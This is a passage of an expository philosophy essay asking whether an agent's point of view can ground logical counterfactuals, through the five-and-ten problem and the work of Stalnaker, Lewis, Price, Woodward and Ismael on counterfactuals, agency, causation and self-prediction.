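# Can the Agent's Point of View Ground Logical Counterfactuals?

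## A program asking what would happen if it chose otherwise

The five-and-ten problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among its options. A computer program can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and its only goal is to end up with as much money as possible. To compare the options, it has to work out what it would get from each. But it will take only one bill, and because it can read its own code, it may be able to work out beforehand which one. Evaluating the other bill then raises the odd question of what would follow if this very program, running exactly as written, gave an output that it does not give.

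Nobody doubts that the program should take the ten, but it is hard to say what makes the comparison come out that way. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses the problem, citing a 2013 note by Benya Fallenstein, to show what goes wrong when an agent is part of the world it reasons about. Demski and Garrabrant wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a centre of agent foundations, a small field that studies in theory what it means for a machine to reason and choose well. In their version, the world is a second program, a few lines long, that pays 10 if the first program returns 10 and 5 if it returns 5. Even in a world this simple, a program that decides by searching for proofs about its payoffs can find a valid proof that taking the ten would bring it nothing, and so take the five.

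A program is deterministic if the same source code, the text of its instructions, always gives the same output for the same input. Its output is then a mathematical fact, like 7 times 8 being 56, and was one before anybody ran the program. A proof system, which is a fixed set of axioms with rules for deriving further statements from them, can prove such facts. Peano arithmetic, the standard system for the whole numbers, proves the output of any program that eventually finishes. A programmer can also write code that contains a full description of itself, a trick called quining, so a program can search for proofs about its own output.

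One reason Demski gives in *Understanding Trust* for studying self-knowing agents is the expectation that powerful AI systems will gain access to their own source code or neural weights. The earlier paper, by Demski and Garrabrant, relies less on that expectation. They write that the case interests them because it exposes a confusion about what the consequences of an action are when everything else is already known, and that their reason for discussing it is not a worry that future machines will run into trouble by inferring their own actions.

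### The match and the closest world

A counterfactual is a statement about what would be true if something false were true. The standard example is "If I had struck this match, it would have lit," said of a match that nobody ever strikes. This is a physical counterfactual, because its "if" part describes an event that did not happen but could have without contradicting logic or mathematics. The program's question is a logical counterfactual, because its "if" part does contradict logic or mathematics.

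Even the counterfactual about striking a match is harder to evaluate than it looks. The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out in 1947 that it depends on many background facts, such as the presence of oxygen and the dryness of the match. Someone evaluating it has to keep those facts and drop others, such as the fact that the match stayed unlit. Goodman suggested keeping the facts that are "cotenable" with the striking. But, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) explains, logical compatibility is too weak a test of cotenability, because a match can be struck and stay unlit without contradiction. A stronger test, keeping whatever would still be true if the match were struck, is circular because it uses a counterfactual to explain counterfactuals.

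The most popular answer among philosophers uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. Stalnaker (1968), in *A Theory of Conditionals*, started with a method for deciding whether to believe an "if" sentence. You add the "if" part to your beliefs, adjust the rest only as much as consistency requires, and see whether the "then" part holds. He turned this into a condition for truth, on which the sentence is true if the "then" part holds in the world where the "if" part is true and which otherwise differs least from ours. David Lewis's 1973 version allows several such worlds to tie for closest to ours and requires the "then" part to hold in all of them. Lewis opened his book with the sentence that if kangaroos had no tails they would topple over, which Arregui (2025), in *Counterfactuals*, describes as a prototype for the whole discussion. To evaluate it, we picture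 a world where kangaroos have no tails but gravity is the same, and in that world they topple over.

The recipe already runs into difficulty with the choice between $5 and $10. LessWrong's *5-and-10*, a wiki page of the online forum that hosts much of this work, gives an informal version in which the program supposes that it will choose the $5. It keeps its belief that it maximises money, so it concludes that $5 must be more money than $10. The program did have to give up some belief to stay consistent, but it gave up the wrong one. This is Goodman's difficulty again, except that the choice of what to hold fixed is now between facts of arithmetic and facts about the program's own code.

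On the standard account, no choice of background will help, because no possible world fits the supposition. If the program returns 10, it returns 10 in every possible world where that code runs correctly. The set of closest worlds in which it returns 5 is therefore empty, and anything is true of every member of an empty set. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles*, compares this to an office with no zebras, where it is true but useless to say that all the zebras in the office are wearing pants. Lewis accepted the result "with a shrug": "If that were so, anything you like would be true!" Stalnaker reached the same result by adding one "absurd world", where every contradiction holds, and evaluating all impossible suppositions there.

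This result doesn't depend on how the two of them set things up. Williamson, who defends the standard view, derives it in a couple of steps in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*. He assumes that whenever A could not hold without B, B would hold if A did, which is hard to deny. Something impossible could not hold at all, so it could not hold without B, whatever B may be. So if it held, B would hold. The same argument works for "not B", so opposite counterfactuals with the same impossible "if" part both come out true.

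For a program that returns 10, then, the statement "if it returned 5, it would get $5" is true, but so are the same statements with $0 or $1 million in place of $5. A program therefore can't use such statements to rank its options.

Williamson argues that we still feel a difference between such sentences because we rely on a rule of thumb that treats opposite counterfactuals as incompatible, and the rule fails when the "if" part is impossible. He also insists that the sentences can be informative, since a person who does not know that something is impossible may learn it from one of them. Both points may well be right, but the program needs one payoff statement to be true and its rivals false, and neither point provides that.

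The opposing camp adds impossible worlds to the possible ones and looks for the closest worlds where the "if" part is true. Then "if Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have eliminated world hunger" can be false, as it sounds. But this approach needs an account of what makes one impossible world closer than another, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no agreement on that. Some philosophers in this camp accept that counterfactuals about impossible chemistry (water being hydrogen peroxide, say) can be false, but still hold that all those whose "if" part contradicts logic are trivially true. The lack of an agreed account is a practical problem for programs. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) ask which laws of logic would fail if a deterministic algorithm gave another output, and how the failure would affect other algorithms,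 but they doubt that these questions are even meaningful.

### A broken machine, or a different program

A computer could output 5 because of a malfunction, such as a stray particle flipping a bit, but that isn't the possibility we have in mind when we ask what would happen if the program output 5. Kocurek discusses a case that shows why. A graduate student writes a program that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic and prints "Contradiction!" if it finds one. The sentence "If this program were to print 'Contradiction!', Peano arithmetic would be consistent" sounds false, even though a malfunctioning computer could print the word while arithmetic remained consistent. It sounds false because we take the sentence to be about the code and assume that the machine runs it properly.

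Considering worlds in which it malfunctions can also mislead an agent. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that nearly always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Going right would then mean that it was insane, with all the bad consequences of insanity. If it keeps going left for that reason, its reasoning is wrong, even though every probability in it is well defined. The world in which it malfunctions is possible, but doesn't show what would happen if the agent went right while working properly.

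One could instead imagine a different program in the same place that returns 5, which is also possible. An outside observer quickly solves the puzzle in roughly this way, by substituting one program, then another, and comparing the payouts. But as the same paper notes, the observer has by then already divided the world into an agent and an environment with a place for the agent, and making that division is most of the difficulty. The program itself starts with only an undivided description of a world that includes its own code somewhere.

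### Other ways to say "if"

Material implication is a simpler conditional than the counterfactual. Under it, "if A, then B" means "not A, or B", so the conditional is true whenever A is false. Stalnaker thought this hopeless as an account of ordinary "if". His example was a Vietnam-era opinion survey with the statement that if the Chinese entered the war, the United States would use nuclear weapons. Being confident that the Chinese would stay out is not enough reason to mark that statement true. But material implication is the conditional in proof systems such as Peano arithmetic, and it is the natural first choice for a program that works by proof.

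Soares and Fallenstein consider a procedure that looks for the best policy, where a policy is a function from everything an agent might observe to the action it would take. (With nothing to observe, as in the five-and-ten problem, a policy is a single act.) They apply it to a program whose only instruction is to return "Low". The environment pays 3 for "High", 2 for "Medium" and 1 for "Low". Peano arithmetic proves that the program does not return "Medium", and therefore proves that if it returns "Medium" the payoff is 3. The procedure may then select "Medium" as the best policy, even though the environment pays more for "High".

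Conditional probability is the other obvious candidate. The probability of B given A is the probability that both hold, divided by the probability of A:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

If A has probability zero, the probability of anything conditional on A is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Standard probability theory gives every logical truth probability 1, so a reasoner that follows it and knows its own code must give probability zero to each output it will not produce.

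The two leading schools of decision theory disagree about which "if" an agent should use when choosing. They split over Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take an opaque box alone, or that box together with a transparent one that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both.

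| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes together | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* summarizes evidential decision theory as the view that an option's worth depends on its evidential connections to possible outcomes. The theory weights the value of each outcome by the probability of that outcome given the act.

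Causal decision theory evaluates an option by what the agent believes that option would cause. In the form Stalnaker proposed in 1972, it weights each outcome by the probability of the counterfactual "if I did this, that would happen."

Suppose the predictor is right 99 times in 100. Evidential theory then values taking one box at $990,000 and taking two at $11,000, so it recommends taking one. Causal theory recommends taking both, because the million is already in place or already absent, and the second box adds $1,000 either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes this as a contrast between auspicious acts, which are signs of a good outcome, and efficacious acts, which help to produce one.

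If a program is certain of its own output, both calculations fail before the differences between them matter. The evidential value of the bill it will not take is zero divided by zero. Stalnaker's formula gives a number, but a misleading one. Suppose the possible payouts are $0, $5 and $10, and the program returns 10. "If it returned 5, it would get $0" is trivially true, and so are the versions with $5 and $10. Each has probability 1, so the formula adds the three payouts together and gives the five-dollar bill a value of $15, compared with $10 for the ten.

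Lewis's own formula avoids this sum. It uses what he called dependency hypotheses, which are full statements of how the things an agent cares about depend causally on its acts. A program given the hypothesis that the payout equals the bill it takes will value the bills correctly. But that hypothesis already states what would happen under either output, which is what the program was trying to compute.

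Newcomb's problem gets harder, too, if the predictor works by running the agent's source code, because the prediction and the act are then outputs of the same computation. Causal theory holds the prediction fixed and varies the act, so it has to consider a case in which one computation gives two different answers. With this kind of predictor, only two of the table's four cells are logically possible.

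Some philosophers, such as Huw Price and Jenann Ismael, explain physical counterfactuals by starting from an agent's situation rather than from possible worlds. The agent deliberates inside the world it describes, does not yet know its own choice, and can act on the future but not on the past. On an agent-perspective account, our talk of causes, and of what would happen if we acted differently, makes sense because we are in that situation. The program with the two bills also deliberates inside the world it describes. But striking a match would have changed something physical, whereas the program's "if" keeps the code, the machine and the bills on the table as they are and supposes only that a mathematical question has a different answer. Can the agent's situation explain that "if" as well?

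## Price: causes as means for a deliberating agent

Before putting that question to a program, we need to see what the agent's situation explains about people, mainly why causes come before their effects. The fundamental laws of physics allow a process to run in either direction of time, so they don't seem to explain this order. David Hume made it part of the definition of causation. When two kinds of event regularly go together, we call the earlier one the cause and the later one the effect. Price and Weslake, in *The Time-Asymmetry of Causation*, find this too weak. Suppose you hold a ticket for a lottery drawn yesterday and have not heard the result. It would be absurd to do something now to make it more likely that your number came up. Hume's definition implies only that nothing you do today would count as a "cause" of the win. But if some act today really guaranteed a win yesterday,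 you would do it whether or not it was called a cause. So a theory of causation ought to explain why people deliberate about later ends and hardly ever about earlier ones.

### Ramsey's deliberator

Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, sketched such an explanation in his 1929 essay *General Propositions and Causality*, which Price quotes at length in *The practical arrow*. Ramsey asked what we believe about the future that we don't believe about the past. He thought the past is settled in the sense that nothing I could now choose to do is relevant, for me, to any past event. He thought it plainly untrue that no present event affects how probable any past event is for us, since we use present events as evidence about the past all the time. Other people may treat my act as evidence about the past, and so may I tomorrow, but while I am choosing, it bears only on the future.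 Ramsey suspected that the whole difference between cause and effect comes from this situation, in which my present action is "an ultimate and the only ultimate contingency."

Ramsey read a deliberator's "If I do p, q will result" as a material implication, "either not-p or q", which looks like the reading that Stalnaker thought hopeless. But Ramsey added that the agent isn't trying to discover whether p is true, because the agent can make it true or false. Price and Weslake add that the agent must believe the "either-or" on the basis of some connection between its halves, and not just because the agent already believes one of them. This condition would exclude the proof used to recommend "Medium" to a program that always returns "Low", since the only ground for that conditional was that the program does not return "Medium".

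Beliefs that meet the condition are common when the outcome comes after the act ("either I don't drop this glass or it breaks") and rare when it comes before. Price and Weslake set out to explain this asymmetry and hope to build an account of causation from it.

In *Two Bits of Noûs From 1979*, Ismael and Price (2006) suggest why an agent's own act might be an exception to the rule that present events are evidence of past ones. They start from a remark by the decision theorist James Joyce that people who are deliberating may legitimately ignore evidence about what they are likely to do. They think it better to say that deliberators have no such evidence, because anything you may ignore isn't evidence. Their hypothesis is that, at the moment of choice, "this is what I do" is both the act and a judgement about the act. The judgement makes itself true, so no evidence constrains it. They compare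 a person's beliefs to a map that grows as the person learns more, and say that agents can put their own acts on the map only by choosing them.

This freedom extends only to the act. Someone deciding whether to jump into a river can't decide how likely a jumper is to get wet, because the choice depends on that probability staying fixed.

### Agent probabilities

Price developed Ramsey's remarks into a theory of causation, first alone in 1991 and then with Peter Menzies in 1993. On this theory, A causes B if bringing about A would be a means of bringing about B, for an agent who treats A as open. Menzies and Price stated the theory in terms of agent probabilities. An agent probability is the probability of an outcome given an act, as judged by someone who regards the act as theirs to choose. It can differ from the probability an observer would assign on hearing of the same act.

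The difference helps with an old difficulty. If a cause were simply an event that raises the probability of another, many mere symptoms would count as causes. Suppose that a gene disposes people both to smoke and to get cancer, and that smoking itself does no harm. Smokers would get cancer more often, and an observer would be right to take smoking as a bad sign, but giving up smoking would protect nobody. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued in 1979 that we need causal notions to tell good strategies from useless ones in such cases. Price and Weslake reply that people who believe in the gene arguably shouldn't treat their own decision as the same sort of evidence, because they know things about their own case that make the statistics about smokers in general a poor guide to it. With the right probabilities, a decision to smoke doesn't raise the chance of cancer, and the theory gets the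 right answer without first using a list of causes.

That reply is weaker if the statistics concern people exactly like the agent, who faced exactly this choice. Price and Weslake call such cases unrealistic and point out that they resemble Newcomb's problem, where intuitions conflict. They also mention that someone who takes only the opaque box might claim to retroactively cause the million to be there. They are willing to allow such exceptions. But a program whose predictor runs a copy of its code is in exactly this position, and for a program the case is realistic.

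Menzies and Price also faced a charge of circularity, since "bringing about" is already a causal notion. They replied by comparing causation to colour. We can teach a child "looks red" by showing samples, without using any other colour word, and we can likewise grasp "bringing about" from our direct experience of doing one thing and thereby achieving another. In *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, Price (2014) prefers a different answer. He now aims to explain how creatures like us came to think in causal terms, a project he calls philosophical anthropology, rather than to analyse what causation is. This explanation requires only that our ancestors were agents, not that they had a concept of agency.

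### Doughnuts and Berlin childhoods

Price's example is a correlation between growing up in Berlin and craving doughnuts later in life. The numbers here are invented. Of 1,000 adults, 100 (10%) grew up in Berlin, and 80 of those (80%) crave doughnuts. Of the other 900, 180 (20%) do. So 260 people crave doughnuts, and 80 of them (about 31%) grew up in Berlin. An observer who learns only that someone craves doughnuts should raise their estimate of the chance that the person grew up in Berlin from 10% to about 31%.

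Now suppose an experimenter gives people a drug that makes anyone who takes it crave doughnuts, and chooses them without regard to where they grew up. Of those who take it, 10% grew up in Berlin, as in the population at large. The craving had been evidence of a Berlin childhood only because people from Berlin were four times as likely as others to have it. The drug makes both groups equally likely to have it, so among people who take the drug, the craving is no longer evidence of a Berlin childhood.

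In the other direction, suppose parents choose to raise a child in Berlin. In Price's story, the child still has an 80% chance of developing the craving.

| | Before | After observing it | After bringing it about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craving: chance of a Berlin childhood | 10% | 31% | 10% |
| Berlin childhood: chance of a craving | 26% | 80% | 80% |

On the agency theory, a Berlin childhood therefore causes doughnut cravings, and doughnut cravings do not cause Berlin childhoods.

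The last 80% is an assumption of the story and doesn't follow from the headcount. If families who loved doughnuts happened to live in Berlin and passed the taste on in their genes, then raising a child from an average family there would leave the chance of a craving at 26%. Changing either the place or the craving would leave the other unchanged, and neither would cause the other. Agents mostly learn by trying which correlations still hold when they act. Ismael and Price compare this to turning the wheel of a vehicle to find out whether it is a bus or a tram. The test can mislead, because hidden cables might happen to steer the tram the same way as every turn of the wheel, but causal beliefs usually start with such tests.

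When an experimenter induces the craving, it loses its link with the past. A correlation has no direction, so the headcount can't explain why. Price explains it by the fact that we deliberate before we act. Anything we bring about on purpose has an unusual history, because our own deliberation comes immediately before it, but it still has its normal consequences. An ordinary craving originates in childhood, for example, while the induced one originates in the experimenter's decision. Price and Weslake give another case. A silver medallion found in the sand with the tiny inscription "CG 1753" may be excellent evidence that a certain Captain Greybeard ended his days on this beach, but not if you have just engraved it yourself.

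The drug and the engraving are the easy cases, because the agent interferes from outside. Price also considers a woman choosing a doughnut for herself. An admirer who hopes that she is a native Berliner may reasonably hope to see her pick one. But it makes no sense for her to pick one in order to have grown up in Berlin, even if she has forgotten where she grew up. Price argues that choosing a doughnut for that purpose would undermine the usual correlation between tastes and birthplaces. This argument applies to a choice made for the sake of her past. If she takes the doughnut simply because she craves it, she could still learn something about her childhood from the choice afterwards, as Ramsey allowed.

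*A Deliberative Account of Causation* (Fernandes 2016) builds this restriction into its definition of a cause. A is a cause of B if and only if deciding on A for the sake of B, in proper deliberation, would be good evidence of B. For example, taking an umbrella causes Tamsin to stay dry if her deciding to take it in order to stay dry is good evidence that she will. Fernandes agrees with Price that such a decision is not good evidence about the past, because deliberation comes before decision. But Fernandes thinks this order also needs explaining, and explains it by an asymmetry in what we can know, which has its source in statistical physics.

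### Agents who face the other way

Price agrees that physics plays a part. Our world has a thermodynamic gradient, meaning that entropy (roughly, disorder) rises from a very low level in the past, and our existence depends on that rise. No doubt this is why we deliberate before we act rather than after. But Price thinks the direction of causation comes from agents, and that physics matters because it shapes them.

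His main argument for this, made in a 1996 book and again in *Causal Perspectivalism* (2005), is a thought experiment about agents in a region of the universe where entropy rises in the opposite direction of time. They remember what we would call their future, and they deliberate at times we would call later than their acts. If such an agent could intervene on a doughnut craving from the later side, the unusual history would lie on that side, and the link with the Berlin childhood would survive. By the test we use, the agent would conclude that the craving caused the childhood. Price holds that neither the agent nor we would be mistaken.

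Price compares "cause" to "foreigner". People across the border mean the same by "foreigner" as we do, but apply it to us. Foreigners are real, and we can count them or be wrong about where they live. But when we found out that they call us foreigners, we learned that foreignness is less objective than we had thought. Menzies and Price did not go this far in 1993. They believed then that only creatures with no powers of action could differ from us about causation, and that these creatures would lack the concept. Price now thinks this was a mistake.

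One could reply that causation really does run the other way in that distant region, because entropy does, so the agents there are right about their region, we are right about ours, and neither judgment depends on a point of view. Price has two further cases that make this reply harder to defend. In one, agents intervene in a virtual environment whose entropy gradient is the reverse of their own, so the direction in which they can act differs from the direction in which entropy rises there. In the other, two wormholes connect us to a remote region, and a pair of clocks sent through them, one through each, would run in opposite directions on arrival. What we could bring about there would depend on which wormhole we used. Someone might doubt that our concept of causation gives a definite answer in such strange cases. But that doubt is enough for Price's argument, because a relation that held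 independently of agents should still have a direction there.

### Woodward's reply

The philosopher of science James Woodward agrees that causation is closely connected with manipulation, but denies that the connection depends on agents. His 2003 book *Making Things Happen* defines causation in terms of interventions. An intervention is a change that sets one variable while cutting its dependence on what normally determines it. The change must also be "surgical", affecting other things only through the variable it sets. Roughly, A causes B if B would change under some intervention on A. This definition doesn't mention choice or deliberation. Human acts, like any other events, count as interventions if they have the right causal features.

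Woodward supports this with a case in which the simple agency test gives the wrong answer. An experimenter freely chooses to give patients a drug that does nothing, but they recover more often because receiving treatment encourages them. By the test, the drug would cause recovery. It does not, because the experimenter's act affects recovery by a route that bypasses the drug. The test can fail in a similar way in a badly run trial if the doctor unknowingly gives the drug to the healthier patients.

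Price accepts all of this. He replies that colour judgements also start naive and improve with correction, as when a shop assistant learns that ties look different under electric light. Similarly, we begin by treating our own free acts as interventions, which they usually are, and learn to spot the exceptions.

Woodward also objects more broadly that causal relations would hold whether or not anyone could exploit them, and he thinks it would be magical thinking to suppose that our interest in manipulating things creates them. Price replies that he doesn't suppose this. He argues that sunsets were red before there were eyes because we apply our own standard of redness to them, and that we apply our own standard of causation to distant galaxies in the same way.

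Which notion comes first is still disputed. Price and Weslake argue that starting from interventions leaves two things unexplained. The first is why our ordinary causal judgements concern only interventions that come from the variable's past, never from its future. The second is why causes matter to an agent making a choice, which the definition of an intervention can't explain because it already uses causal terms. They say deliberation can be described purely in terms of what the agent believes and leaves open. Fernandes similarly objects that Woodward explains control and causation in the same terms and so can't use one to show why we should care about the other.

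These arguments count against treating intervention as the whole explanation of why we think causally. They give less support to the claim that the causal relation itself depends on a point of view. DeWitt (2026), in *Pragmatist Realism about Causation*, defends an intermediate position, on which we identify causes through our concerns and practices but the relation we identify is objective. DeWitt also argues that Price's case for perspectivalism depends on an unacceptable premise.

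### What the account needs from an agent

Price's later work describes the deliberator in abstract terms, so we can ask who or what fits the description. Deliberators divide matters of fact into options and a fixed background. The options include what they control directly and what they can achieve by means of it. The background is everything else, including whatever they know or could find out before choosing.

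The act must not already be settled for the agent. Price holds that you can't coherently think you know something in advance and also think you are still deciding it. Not knowing isn't enough, because an observer may be just as ignorant of what someone will do. The agent must also be able to choose one of the options and make it true for the sake of something else.

The background has to stay fixed while the agent compares options, and what belongs in it varies with the context. If a patient dies for lack of antibiotics, we don't blame a stranger in a distant city who could have brought some, because we treat the stranger's staying at home as part of the background. Woodward uses this example and admits that choosing the background brings a small element of subjectivity into his theory.

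Finally, the deliberation has to lie on one side of the act, as it does for people because they deliberate before they act. Without this asymmetry, an agent could be free, ignorant and well informed about the background, and still have no reason to expect the link to hold from childhood to craving but not from craving to childhood.

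## Ismael: records, interference and the open future

Jenann Ismael has worked closely with Price and describes her account as a footnote to his, but she begins with physics and brings in the deliberating agent later. Her *The Open Universe* (2023) takes up a remark the physicist Roger Penrose made in 1979, that the hardest arrow of time to understand is our feeling that time moves forward and turns possibilities into facts. Penrose thought this feeling includes a sense that we can affect the future but can't change the past, and that we don't have it merely because we know more about the past than about the future. Ismael agrees, and tries to explain that sense without assuming that causes run forward in time.

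### Where records come from

Ismael borrows three assumptions from the philosopher David Albert. The first is that matter obeys the classical laws of motion, which work equally well in both directions of time. The second, the Past Hypothesis, is that the universe had very low entropy in the distant past. The third, the Statistical Postulate, assigns probabilities to the exact positions and momenta of a system's particles when we know only what the system looks like on a large scale. Each possible combination of positions and momenta is a point in a space with six dimensions per particle, three for position and three for momentum. Among the combinations that fit the system's large-scale appearance, the probability of any group is proportional to its volume in that space.

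To predict the future, an idealised agent starts with everything visible now, spreads probability over the arrangements consistent with it, and runs the laws forward. She will expect cream to disperse in coffee and ice to melt in warm water, but she won't learn which path a skier will take across a patch of snow in the next ten minutes.

To find out about the past, she runs the laws backward. Because the laws work the same way in both directions, this calculation alone would make it likely that a half-melted ice cube was more melted an hour ago, and that tracks in the snow formed by chance. She needs the Past Hypothesis to keep only the histories that started with low entropy, which make a skier the likely origin of the tracks. So tracks, bones and scars carry detailed information about the past, and we have nothing comparable for the future. Philosophers still dispute the details of Albert's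 theory, but Ismael relies only on this result, which she thinks any adequate theory must deliver.

### Choosing which records to leave

An agent can use the same calculation to work out what her acts will lead to. If she supposes that she walks across a sandy beach, adds the walk to what she knows, and runs the laws forward, she should expect footprints. If she supposes that she drops an ice cube into warm water, she should expect it to be half melted in a few minutes and the water to be cooler. A house is a more durable trace of the same kind. On this view, an effect is a record that the agent can expect her act to leave, and an intelligent agent chooses her acts to leave such records. Ismael concludes that our power over the future is "just the flip side" of our having records of the past.

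Ismael points out that she used only hypotheticals here, not counterfactuals. A hypothetical concerns what to expect if something that may yet happen does happen. The agent needs only the probability of each outcome given the act, and doesn't have to decide which possible world is closest. Ismael's *Author Response to Commentaries* (2024), in the same journal issue, mentions another advantage of hypotheticals. Albert and Fernandes use counterfactuals in their related accounts, which exposes those accounts to counterexamples in which a past fact depends, in a fragile way, on a present act.

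This choice also limits what the derivation covers. Someone who has not yet decided between the beach and the road can ask what to expect from each. After she has taken the road, "if she had taken the beach, she would have left footprints" is a counterfactual, and the derivation gives no rule for it. A program that is certain of its output has the same problem before it acts, because probabilities given the other output are undefined. So hypotheticals can help the program only if something keeps it from being certain, as Ismael thinks something does for agents like us.

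### The computer that cannot answer "no"

Suppose a computer holds everything we know and has to answer any question of physical fact. If someone asks it whether the answer it is about to display is "no", it will be wrong whichever answer it gives. If it displays "no", the answer was "no", so it should have displayed "yes". If it displays "yes", the answer was not "no", so it should have displayed "no".

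Yet the question is only about which word will appear on a screen. Another computer could answer it correctly, and so could this one at any other time. Its builders also cannot solve the problem by declaring that this one question has no answer. A camera may film the screen, and a person in the room may read the word aloud, so the builders would have to say that questions about the film and the person's report have no answer either.

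Ismael uses "interference" for the effect that representing or predicting something has on the thing represented. Interference is negative when it makes the representation false, as with the computer, and positive when it makes the representation true. It is positive, for example, when a man's worry that his partner will leave drives her away, or when an analyst's forecast that share prices will rise makes them rise.

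A device that does the opposite of any prediction revealed to it is another case of negative interference. Michael Scriven introduced the puzzle in 1965, and Ismael discusses it at length in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019). Her example is a box with a red light and a green light. When someone enters a prediction of which light it will flash, it flashes the other. A short deterministic program could control the box. Even a predictor who knows exactly how the box works and has unlimited time to calculate will be wrong. But a bystander who sees the prediction go in, and doesn't enter one of their own, will be right every time.

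It helps to compare this box with two others.

| What the box does | Input "red" | Input "green" | Predictions that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flashes red whatever the input | Red | Red | "Red" |
| Flashes the opposite of the input | Green | Red | None |
| Flashes the colour in the input | Red | Green | Both |

Anyone who gets the first box wrong has missed a fact or made a mistake. No further fact would help anyone correctly predict the box that flashes the opposite of the predicted colour. The predictor can't be wrong about the box that flashes the predicted colour, so they can predict whichever colour they prefer.

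Ismael thinks our decisions are like that last case. If you ask yourself what you will decide, any answer you settle on is true, because settling on it is deciding. Your decision also affects other things, so you can choose it for those effects.

Her reply to the physicist Carlo Rovelli applies this to a deterministic chess program playing White. The program could predict a game between other programs, even if one is an exact copy of itself. When it tries to predict its own game, it reaches its first move, where several continuations are consistent, and there "the prediction becomes a decision." This is less clear if the program can also read its own code, because the code will produce only one of those moves.

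### Why a perfect predictor would not help

Ismael argues that no being inside the world could know enough to predict which light the opposing box will flash, even if the past and the laws fix it. The future follows only from the total state of the world, and a list of past events, however long, leaves open whether something else exists that could change the outcome. This is Ismael's reply to the worry that the box threatens determinism, since a being that knew the past and the laws should be able to predict the flash.

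Relativity theory makes the gap easier to see. Nothing travels faster than light, so an influence may reach you tomorrow that nobody where you are could know about today. *On Explaining Temporally Asymmetric Experiences* (Braddon-Mitchell and Miller, 2024) illustrates this with a Larry Niven story in which the core of the galaxy has exploded. The radiation is heading for Earth as fast as any news of it, so the sky looks normal until the radiation arrives.

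One might instead explain our failure to predict ourselves by the limits of computation. Seth Lloyd argues that we think we are free because, in general, we can't learn what we will decide without going through something at least as complex as the deciding. Ismael rejects this explanation because, even if you had a faster method, you could look at its result and then do the opposite. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller argue that a finite machine can't predict itself in full detail, because it would have to contain a model of itself. Adding the model would make the machine larger, which would require a larger model, and so on without end. This argument would hold even for a machine that never acted against a prediction, but it rules out only complete self-prediction, not rough guesses.

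### More than ignorance

According to Ismael, the openness of the future is more than ignorance. She separates interference from two more familiar obstacles to knowledge, ignorance and disturbance. If a wall blocks your view, you are ignorant of what is behind it. If you open the fridge to check whether the light inside is on, you disturb what you wanted to observe. In both cases there was a fact before you looked, and it did not depend on what you thought. Interference is more like reaching for an object floating in water and pushing it away with the motion of your arm.

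She also contrasts a detective with a patient. The detective suspects a burglar, then the husband, then the butler, but changing suspects does not alter who committed the crime. The patient must choose between lifelong medicine and a risky operation that might cure the condition, and keeps changing their mind. Whether the operation takes place depends on what they finally decide.

Another commentator, Zijian Zhu, objected that Ismael slides from unstable beliefs to unstable facts. She replied that we can't separate the two, since our beliefs are part of the world and affect what happens in it. Her argument shows only that a patient who is still deciding can't treat the outcome as something already there to find out, though that may be enough for an account of deliberation. It doesn't show that there is no fact about whether the patient will have the operation. Ismael herself says that "the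 objective facts are the objective facts," and that from a detached point of view the whole of history simply is.

Braddon-Mitchell and Miller doubt that interference stops us from knowing what we will choose. They give the example of Pippa, who works in Michigan and is considering a job in Hong Kong. During a break from weighing the two, she thinks that she is almost certain to stay, given what she knows of her own character. Then she goes back to deliberating and decides to stay. The part of her mind that made the prediction had no influence on the part that was deliberating, so nothing interfered with the prediction. In reply, Ismael accepts that people can predict their own choices, and says that her husband can predict what she will order in a restaurant. She stresses that Pippa could have responded to the prediction by proving it wrong. So interference gives agents the power to overturn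 a prediction if they learn of it and want to, but it doesn't guarantee that they are ignorant of their own choices.

The critics also question how much the argument from relativity adds. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller note that nobody could gather or process all the information that does reach us, so a further limit in principle hardly explains why the future feels open. Rovelli (2024), in *Comment on Jenann Ismael's "The Open Universe"*, adds that the puzzle would arise even inside a perfectly sealed box, which no outside influence could reach. A program whose output depends only on its code and its input is in much the same position as someone in that box, so any openness for it would have to come from interference.

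Rovelli does not think the paradoxes are needed either. He sees the "no" question as an instruction to print "yes" if you print "no" and "no" if you print "yes", which we can dismiss as self-contradictory. In his view, the future is open to an agent simply because its deliberation helps to determine what happens. Ismael agrees, and says she used the paradox because it shows interference in its purest form.

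### What self-reference leaves out

Ismael states that self-reference has no direction in time. When the computer answers the question about "no", the answer and the thing it describes are the same word on the same screen. A sentence that asserts its own falsity has the same structure. Ismael expects to find interference in formal systems and board games as well as in physics. With the opposing box, the flash comes after the prediction and is causally linked to it.

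Thermodynamics makes interference run towards the future. Our predictions guide our acts, and our acts leave records only at later times. Agents also depend on the thermodynamic gradient for energy and for records to learn from.

In her reply to Zhu, Ismael describes how one could check that our choices make no difference to the past. For each act the agent might choose, one combines that decision with everything visible now, runs the laws backward, and keeps only histories with a low-entropy beginning. One then compares the results. If a past event has left any trace, even one that nobody will ever find, the trace already carries the information about that event, so the event's probability is the same whichever act the agent chooses. Ismael leaves open whether records make the past completely independent of our choices or only independent enough for practical purposes.

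### Price's observer who never acts

Price, who wrote one of the commentaries, argues that interference does not give an observer any control. He borrows the angels who watch over Berlin in Wim Wenders's film *Wings of Desire*. In Price's version, each angel sits on one Berliner's shoulder and tries to predict what that person will do. The angels have no wishes about the outcome and make no decisions. But an angel's presence unsettles some Berliners in ways the angel can't foresee, so some predictions are self-defeating.

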